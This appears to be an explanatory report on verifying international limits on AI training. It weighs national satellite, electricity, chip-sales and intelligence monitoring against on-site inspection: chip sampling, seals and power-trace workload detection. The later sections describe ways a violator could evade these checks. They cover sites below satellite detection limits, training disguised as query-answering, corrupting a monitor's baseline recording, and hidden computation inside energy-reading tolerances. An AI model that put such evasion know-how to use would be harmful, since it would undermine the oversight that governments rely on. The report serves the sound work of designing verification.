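# Multilateral Inspection of AI Training Runs as a Supplement to National Verification

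## National monitoring, international inspection and the question between them

Multilateral inspection of AI training is a proposal for an international body to send its own staff to data centres to check whether states are keeping an agreement about the AI models they train. No such agreement appears to be in force. States can already monitor their rivals from outside, without permission, using satellites, trade records and intelligence. It is an open question whether inspectors would tell states anything they could not learn alone, and whether states would let their own monitoring ability decline once inspections began.

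There are no inspections of AI training to study, so the evidence has to come from technical analysis of chips and data centres, the history of arms control, and formal argument about incentives. The way inspectors and intelligence services worked together on nuclear weapons is documented, but it is an inference that they would work together in the same way on data centres.

### What a training run needs

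A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the arithmetic that adjusts them until the model performs well. A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains it further, using many chips over days to months. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions or multiplications. Many proposed rules use a compute threshold and apply only to runs that exceed a set number of FLOP.

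Suppose a training run needs 10^26 FLOP and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. (Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents.) The run then takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14), or 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which is about 7,900 years on a single chip. A hundred thousand chips would need 29 days, and if each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts throughout. Ten thousand chips would draw 14 megawatts but need 290 days. These are round assumptions and describe no actual run, but anyone trying to hide one faces the same trade-off, because a smaller site takes longer to do the same computation on the same type of chip.

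The chips also have to exchange results constantly while they train. Because slow links leave expensive chips idle, developers prefer to put them close together, in one building or on one campus. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the site needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power supply.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that does not represent the UN's own position, rests much of its case on physical facts about computing. The most capable models need huge amounts of computing, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy, and governments can restrict access to chips. Chips and their operations can also serve as a measure. Only a few companies have enough chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC,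 makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. If the doubling continues, though, the largest runs will grow about sixteenfold in two years, so a threshold that covers a handful of runs when an agreement is signed may soon cover a great many.

Compute gets this attention partly because a limit on the computation that goes into a model is easier to check than a limit on what the model can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concedes that techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak for one party to verify those workings reliably to another.

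A data centre's chips, power and cooling indicate its computing capacity, but not how that capacity is used. The same site can train a new model one month and answer customers' queries with an old one the next. An outside analyst may estimate a site's capacity quite well and still not know whether a forbidden training run took place there. Much of the case for inspection starts from this limit on outside monitoring.

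### The vocabulary of checking

Imagine an agreement under which states must report every data centre above a certain size and may not carry out training runs above a compute threshold. State A photographs a site in State B from orbit, buys customs data on chip shipments and intercepts an engineer's messages. All of this is monitoring, which means collecting information about what a party does. When A's analysts set the material beside B's reports and judge whether B has kept the agreement, they are doing verification. Two governments can hold the same photographs and disagree about what they prove, so more monitoring does not automatically settle a dispute. (The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses "verification" more loosely, for any party's ability to attest to what another has done, companies included.)

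A's satellite and listening stations are national technical means, the arms control term for a state's own instruments for watching other states without their permission. Purchased customs data falls outside the term, although the same analysts may use it. National capacity is broader and covers the staff, instruments, data and expertise a state can use to monitor AI training on its own. A state could keep all its satellites, which it needs for other purposes, and still lose the few people who can estimate from a picture of a cooling plant how many chips are underneath.

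The data centres that B has reported are declared sites, and any that B has left out are undeclared. A routine inspection is a scheduled or random visit to a declared site. A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site, prompted by a party's request or an anomaly. Routine inspection alone will not find a secret data centre, because inspectors visit only the sites B has declared. A challenge inspection might, but someone must first have grounds to suspect a particular site, and those grounds will usually come from monitoring.

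### Two senses of "national verification"

"National monitoring" can mean that a state watches other states, or that it supervises the AI developers on its own territory through registration, reporting duties and audits. The worry that international inspectors might displace national effort concerns the first meaning. Domestic supervision is also relevant because inspectors need records to work from, and national regulators are the most likely to hold them.

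The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme that connects national monitoring with international inspection. A developer notifies its host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The computing provider then checks the notification before granting access to large amounts of computing power. If the notice goes to the host government, an international inspector starts from that government's files. These files are useful against a company that is hiding a run from its own regulator. They are much less useful when the government is the violator or has decided to look away, because the inspector is then relying on the suspect's own account. The board says that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight, and the same reasoning applies to states that report on themselves.

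### Four ways to arrange it

Each state can monitor others on its own, with or without an agreement. This requires no negotiation and exposes none of the monitoring state's secrets. A state can learn only what it can see, buy or intercept from outside, which for data centres includes their construction and power supply but much less of what the chips are computing. Few states have good satellites and large intelligence services, so some learn far more than others.

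Two states can inspect each other, a problem that Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares to arms control, where the relevant information is incomplete, sensitive and sometimes deliberately obscured. States fear that a rival will exploit any weaknesses it discovers, and companies fear revealing the insights behind their commercial lead. For the United States and China, Harack proposes using computer code for much of the inspection. Both sides examine the code in advance, it runs on one side's private data, and the other side receives only the result. He notes that no one can prove a human inspector has forgotten what he saw. Harack does not think that today's commercial version of the technique would withstand a determined great power, and for the most sensitive material he proposes a secure data centre that both sides oversee.

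Another weakness of a bilateral treaty is that it would give neither Washington nor Beijing a right to enter data centres in countries that had not signed it. Developers can rent computing in a third country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists among the ways around checks that depend on where chips are. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

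Alternatively, a multilateral inspectorate can send its own staff to visit sites on behalf of all the parties. A third country that joins therefore opens its data centres too, and a small state with no satellites receives findings it could not have produced itself. But all the parties have to trust the inspectorate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds checks built into the chips especially attractive where the parties cannot agree on a third party to do the auditing, which implies that such a body may be hard to set up.

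States can also combine the two approaches, monitoring with their own instruments while an international inspectorate visits sites. Each may inform the other. A satellite image can justify a challenge inspection, and if the rules let states see an inspector's count of the chips in one hall, national analysts can use it to correct their estimates for many other halls. Draft AI treaties divide this work in different ways, and in a combined system each government may still make the final judgement on compliance.

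### Knowledge and effort

Whether international inspection is a good supplement depends on how much it adds to what states know and how much it reduces their own monitoring. These two effects are easy to confuse, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why they should be considered separately.

Inspection can add information at every site it covers and still lower the overall chance of catching a violation, if states relax their own monitoring in response. Suppose national monitoring alone would catch a given violation 50 per cent of the time, inspectors alone would catch it 40 per cent of the time, and the two fail independently. Both miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so together they catch 70 per cent. If states then relax because inspectors are present, and the national detection rate falls to 10 per cent, both miss with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Together they now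 catch 46 per cent, less than the 50 per cent that national monitoring originally caught alone. The break-even point is a national detection rate of about 17 per cent.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the two methods fail independently. Inspectors will not visit an undeclared data centre that no satellite has spotted, so both methods may fail on the same cases, and the combined figure would then be lower than 70 per cent. It could be higher if inspection findings improve national estimates. National monitoring effort also need not fall, because a state that must produce evidence before it can demand a challenge inspection has a reason to keep its analysts.

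### Where the politics stands

Governments have so far agreed on nothing that resembles inspection. The most prominent arrangement is between the United States and China. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. The American side said that chip export controls were outside the talks. At a press conference, China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' existing trade consultations (华尔街见闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Later that week Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up the channel and a continuing dialogue, which was to meet by November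 (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

An incident channel involves no inspection. The government that has had the incident decides whether to report it and what to say, and nothing made public gives the other government a right to visit a data centre, count chips or read a log. A state that quietly exceeded a training limit without anything going wrong would have no incident to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

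The US and China held further talks in November but put little in writing. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods falls well short of letting the other side observe the tests. After the meeting, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI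 but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two governments confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again within the trade consultations, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The latest accounts are from the days before that round.

A multilateral inspectorate seems further off than a bilateral deal. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would presumably include an international body with the right to enter American data centres.

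Pressure to change course also comes from inside the industry. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control over AI and urging researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. In VOA's account, neither proposes a way to check that anyone has slowed down. American regulators could enforce a pause that bound only American developers through domestic supervision, but if China joined, each government would need some way to know that the other's large training runs had stopped.

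## What a state can learn about foreign AI training without access

A government that wants to know whether a rival has stopped its large training runs will probably start with the data centers, because it can photograph them by satellite without the rival's permission. Intelligence services do not disclose how much they learn this way, but civilian researchers publish similar work based on commercial images. Their results give a rough minimum for what a well-equipped state could learn.

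### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation builds its public database of large AI data centres. Its analysts usually start from a news report, a permit or a company announcement, then look for the building. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre is usually surrounded by some combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

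The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary daylight images are better for following construction than for discovering unknown sites or monitoring finished ones. On 21 April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework, if that is what Khazna meant, was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, which had permits for 15. Those photographs were taken from a chartered plane, but satellite images could also have shown how many turbines there were. An analyst could check another state's declarations against images in much the same way.

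Daylight images do not show the inside of a finished building, although images taken during construction may show where the rows of computers will go. Daylight images are also poor evidence of activity. Parked cars, for example, suggest little more than that staff are on site.

A thermal camera may show whether a data centre is running, and perhaps how hard, because its walls, roof, chillers and substations give off heat. The commercial provider SatVu launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists left thermal imaging to future research, so it did not test in its study how well the method works on data centres.

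### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Analysts can work back from a site's cooling equipment to its power. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from visible features, such as the number and diameter of its fans. Analysts count the units in an image and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

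IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by a further factor, usually 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, gives the peak power of the whole facility.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model predicted a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

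Going from power to chips takes another step:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

The second overhead covers processors, memory, networking and other equipment around the AI chips, and Epoch AI often sets it at 1.74. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and 700-watt chips would then hold 100,000,000 ÷ (700 × 1.74), or about 82,000 chips. Multiplying the chip count by each chip's speed and dividing by the speed of an H100 gives the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

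The type of chip is the weak point in estimating a site's computing capacity, because it can't be seen from above. Analysts infer it from who owns the building and when it opened, and a wrong guess can change the estimate a lot. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of power as Chinese ones. Two sites with identical cooling could therefore differ in computing capacity by the same factor.

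Epoch AI reports that its power estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values from other evidence, such as known chip numbers. The researchers tuned the model on some of that evidence, so the range probably makes it look more accurate than it is. They expect 80 per cent of estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but some errors are larger. When they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not work for Amazon's standard data centre, because the building can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside.

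An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would be a problem for a treaty that set an exact cap on each site's capacity, but it matters much less to an analyst who only needs to tell a site with 10,000 chips from one with 100,000.

### The Huawei site at Horinger

A Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a better guide to monitoring between rivals than a Google building with published permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that three buildings there were running by August, with 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s.

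The analysts used small details in the images to estimate when each building started. Moving fans leave coloured artefacts in satellite images, and the analysts relied partly on these to judge that Building 1 was running by June 2025. In March 2026 they saw what looked like water vapour above some of Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. They counted Building 4 as operational only in May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

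The estimate of what is inside relies on other evidence. According to Xataka, the study used Huawei's chip sales and an assumed delay between sale and installation to estimate that the buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs. Epoch AI also adjusts for a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the surrounding district are in use. A satellite image would probably not show whether the buildings were fuller or emptier than the district average.

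The power estimate has better support. The cooling equipment on four buildings, including one not yet running, implied a capacity of 286 megawatts. Xataka reports that the researchers compared this with the capacity of the substation, 304 megawatts, and of the backup generators, 230 megawatts. These figures measure slightly different things from the cooling estimate, but a serious miscount of the fans would probably have shown up in the comparison.

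Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The researchers made this estimate without entering the site. But they expected Building 2 to start running in December because of a Chinese local government notice that it had passed a completion step in September.

### Electricity data

A data centre's electricity records would be more direct evidence than its fans. A data centre draws a high and nearly constant load, which ought to stand out in a utility's records because most commercial buildings use much less power at some hours than at others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, points out that many other customers have similar loads. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants run continuously, and the US government has identified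 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. A utility would see a steady load of 10 megawatts but could not tell from the load alone that it came from an AI data centre.

A foreign state would also have to obtain the records, which normally requires the utility's cooperation. From outside, it can mostly see equipment such as substations and turbines, which indicates the maximum supply, not actual use. Epoch AI says that data centres typically use an average of 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity. At a site of Horinger's present size, the difference between the two is 34 megawatts, enough to power more than 20,000 chips at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier.

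### Chip production and sales records

Analysts can also estimate how many AI chips are produced, without tracing them to particular buildings. Production is unusually concentrated. TSMC dominates manufacturing, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Analysts can therefore estimate total output fairly easily from company revenues and average chip prices. Where a company publishes less, they can use the supply of a scarce component to estimate its maximum output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

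Knowing how many chips exist does not tell a state where they are. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, facilities with a known location held 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, while researchers could trace 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to an owner. (The "chips" are very likely H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents and calls that roughly a quarter of the world total.)

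The 15 per cent figure is out of date. It matches Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of global AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI is a small research organisation and roughly tripled its coverage in a year, so a large intelligence agency may well locate more.

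The coverage is very uneven, though. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of the database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. American local governments often put permits online, and American companies advertise their projects. Chinese analysts relying on open sources alone would therefore have much more to work with when studying the United States than American analysts would when studying China.

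Of the 4.5 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not assign to a company, 1.12 million belonged to unspecified owners in China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That remainder is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest undeclared cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because it leaves room for a cluster about the size of Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

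### Financial and customs data

Tracing chips to owners depends heavily on company accounts. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not usually say how much each one buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides that revenue using financial analysts' estimates and compares the results with each customer's capital spending. The initial estimates gave Meta 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed constant, chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, during a rush to build AI data centres. The researchers thought this implausible and raised the share to about 13 per cent.

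Such adjustments are reasonable, but another analyst might make different ones. Amazon's capital spending is harder to interpret because it includes warehouses as well as data centres. Customs and sales records may not show which company ends up with the chips, because Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors. Smuggled chips may not appear under their true description, and Epoch AI does not explicitly model how many reach mainland China.

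Estimates of China's total computing capacity show how large the uncertainty can be. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* combines chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western capacity to reach a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI services need, is 2.8 million. The close match depends on the second estimate's assumption that about 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, within a plausible range of 10 to 30 per cent. Assuming 10 per cent raises that estimate to 5.6 million, and assuming 30 per cent lowers it to 1.9 million.

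The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the current total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews. This covers the same broad categories as the lower estimates, including about a million that Chinese users reach through foreign cloud services. The estimates' different dates may explain part of the gap, but a government would struggle to base a formal accusation on totals this far apart.

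Even a correct record of ownership may not identify who is doing the training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies. Google's AI laboratory has access to only part of Google's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, because Google rents much of it to other firms or uses it for other purposes. ChinaTalk argues that the American government needs cloud providers to check who their customers are, because it cannot otherwise know how China uses rented computing. That would be a domestic rule for American companies, but it would give the government information about foreign training that satellites could not collect.

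### Human sources and whistleblowers

People who work on a project can say what it is for. In September 2026 TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. The report's sources also said that the chips would answer users' queries and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train models on them. An image could eventually confirm the size of the site, but not how DeepSeek planned to use the chips.

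The report described intentions. The schedule depended on how many chips Huawei could make, and a company can change what it plans to run after the chips arrive. Sources can also be mistaken or dishonest, and a rival government may feed them false information. An intelligence service will try to check one account against another, which is easier when thousands of people work on a project. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces, and they suggest whistleblower programmes to fill some of the gaps. These programmes depend on insiders willing to take a risk that is probably greatest in the states that publish least.

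### Signals intelligence

Intercepting communications might reveal a training run more directly than any other remote method. Engineers discuss schedules, failures and results, and a message about a run could establish its purpose and size. But interception might produce only fragments, or nothing, if the developer protects its communications well. An analyst who finds no mention of a forbidden run therefore cannot conclude that none took place.

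There is almost no public evidence on how well interception works against AI developers. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss signals intelligence and geophysical sensing, which looks for physical disturbances around a facility, only in outline, and do not estimate the size of site at which either would fail. It is therefore hard to test claims that a great power could learn nearly everything by these means, or very little. A state that intercepted decisive evidence would still have to choose whether to reveal it to an inspectorate.

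### Why small sites are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming about 1 kilowatt per chip. A data centre of that size may occupy only 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chiller plants. This is unusual for a small building. In the United States, just 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the cooling equipment resembles ordinary air conditioning.

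There are also far more small sites to check than large ones. One estimate in the paper puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures exclude other buildings that an analyst might mistake for data centres.

The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer's 2025 image classifier, which looks for data centres in satellite pictures, found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four, all between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to fix the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the classifier's success with real data centres does not show how many factories it would mistake for data centres across a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large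 sites without knowing roughly where to look. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

How much this matters depends on the compute threshold. Four proposals that the paper reviews would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three of these limits, again assuming each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

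| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, a single site small enough to escape satellites would need most of a decade to exceed it, and national monitoring might find most suspicious facilities. If the limit is 10^24, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed it in a month. Satellites would then be a weak defence, as would inspectors with no leads on where to go. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the problem to grow, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous capability, so the limit would have to fall over time to cover the same danger.

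### Which states have the means

The United States, Russia and China operate large fleets of reconnaissance satellites and extensive signals intelligence services. France, Germany, Italy, Israel, India and Japan have their own imaging satellites, but fewer of them. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share signals intelligence with the United States under a long-standing arrangement. Most other countries have to buy images or ask an ally.

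Satellite images are not especially expensive. The Federation of American Scientists reports prices of hundreds to several thousand dollars for each recent high-resolution image, and the European Space Agency gives away lower-resolution images that can show land clearing. Epoch AI lists seven high-resolution images of Horinger, which at those prices would cost between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars. Almost any government could afford to follow a handful of known sites. It would also need people who can interpret the images, which takes years of experience. During a crisis, a commercial supplier or its government might refuse to provide images.

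Commercial satellite imagery narrows the intelligence gap between large and small states when they already know where to look. It helps a small state much less in searching a large country, and there is no comparable market in intercepted messages. An ally can share its conclusions but withhold the evidence, so the small state must decide how far to trust those conclusions. A small state would therefore probably gain more new information from an inspectorate's findings than the United States or China would.

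### What the chips are computing

A state can use good images and paperwork to establish that a large data centre exists and roughly how much computing it could do, but can learn little from them about what the centre is used for. Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis of a site, its researchers sometimes do not know who uses the site or how much of it each user has.

If the estimate for Horinger is accurate, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, or ten such runs in a year, at the speed per chip assumed for the table. It could also spend the whole year answering queries. The fans would turn and vapour would rise from the cooling towers in both cases, so neither sign would show which the site was doing. An insider or an intercepted message might reveal this, but a state cannot count on having either, and checking the workload itself generally requires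 access to the site or its equipment.

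## What inspectors at a data centre can establish

Inspectors with a right of entry could open a server and see which chips it contains, something outside analysts have to guess. Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei site at Horinger, for example, depends on which chips are in the racks. Even inside the building, inspectors would find it harder to establish whether those chips have taken part in a forbidden training run. The evidence on what such access would reveal comes from published proposals and laboratory tests.

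### Declaring and counting the chips

An inspection begins with the operator's declaration. No treaty specifies what it must contain, but the main proposals require a list of every AI chip on the site, with serial numbers, and a record of the work the chips have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives inspectors two tasks, which are to confirm that the declared work is real and permitted, and to confirm that the chips have done nothing else.

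*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how to check a single chip. The inspector picks it at random from the list, finds it and reads the serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip. A match shows that this is the right chip and that the owner has not secretly sold it. The inspector then reads a log of the chip's activity and checks for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism. A host that does not want inspectors in its data centre could send the chosen servers to a neutral site, with the storage drives removed. Chips do not yet appear to keep the kind of log Shavit describes, so for now an inspector could do little more than confirm their identity.

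Even that would let inspectors calculate the site's capacity without the assumptions about sales dates and rack use behind the Horinger estimate.

A count of chips goes out of date as soon as someone moves one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore combines counting with security cameras, mainly to show that declared chips stay in the building. Inspectors could also seal the racks with tags or enclosures that show damage if anyone opens them.

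Seals are hard to keep intact because hardware breaks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses records from Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model to estimate one unexpected failure for about every 50,000 chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips would then have about 48 failures a day. Many may need only a restart, but technicians would probably have to open some sealed servers every day. The inspectorate would need a repair procedure that an operator could not use to remove working chips.

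### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. Suppose an operator has altered a fraction f of the chips, for example by disabling their logs, and inspectors check n chips at random. One check misses with probability 1 − f, and all n miss with probability (1 − f)^n. So:

Chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If an operator has altered 1 per cent of its chips and inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99^300). Three hundred checks work about as well at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 10,000, provided that the operator has altered 1 per cent in both cases. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so a team of ten would need about eight working days to check 300.

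The 95 per cent figure depends on several assumptions:

- The inspectors choose the chips, and the host cannot repair or swap them before the check.
- The list is complete, because inspectors cannot draw a chip that is not on it.
- Inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they notice only half, the chance of finding one falls to 78 per cent.
- Each draw is independent of the others.

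Inspectors could easily break the last assumption by trying to save time. Suppose each server holds eight chips and the operator has altered whole servers. Inspectors who check every chip in 38 servers examine 304 chips but make only 38 independent draws, so their chance of finding an altered chip is 32 per cent.

The 1 per cent is also arbitrary. It is better to derive f from the compute threshold, which determines how many chips a violator needs. At the speed assumed earlier, a run that reaches 10^27 FLOP within a year occupies about 79,000 H100s. At a site with 100,000 H100s, two random checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a chip used in the run, assuming that every such chip carries evidence of it. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 790 chips, so inspectors would have to check about 380, rising to about 3,800 for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which needs 79.

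Shavit's formula accounts for the chance that a chip used in the run holds no evidence of it. In his scheme, each chip logs a snapshot of the model at random moments, on average once every ten days. The chance that a chip logs at least one snapshot in a month is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. He calculates that inspectors would need to make 771 chip inspections a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP somewhere among 100,000 H100s. The figure applies only to runs that continue to twice the threshold, because a snapshot from before the threshold does not prove a violation.

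He also estimates the staff needed for a worldwide system. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of that size. This would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had in 2021. The assumed stock equals 30 million H100-equivalents, still more than the 20.2 million in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used. But the workload rises as the threshold falls, and at 10^24 FLOP the same formula gives about 2,300 inspectors.

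### Measuring power

The chips' electricity use may show what they are computing. In each training step, the chips process some data, calculate how to correct the model, and update its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The update causes a short dip in power that does not occur when a model answers queries.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software distinguished between training, answering queries and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on previously unseen models.

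The researchers then tried to disguise training as query-answering in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had no earlier examples of that disguise. The fourth mixed small updates to part of the model into a stream of ordinary queries, and the software caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a violator who used them would need more chips or time.

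*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, and the chip was idle for most of those hours. But if the rate held, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 270,000 false alarms a day. Even a true alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which may have an innocent explanation. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and did not test whether one probe could cover several chips.

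The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm level, the monitor missed the best-disguised training run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and later run known training on the chip to test the monitor.

Power readings could also put a limit on how much computing took place, whatever its purpose, since every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work can use anywhere from 2 to 3 joules per unit of computing. An operator who declares 100 units can do them with 200 joules, but the inspector has to accept a reading of up to 300. The operator could use the other 100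 joules to run 50 hidden units at 2 joules each.

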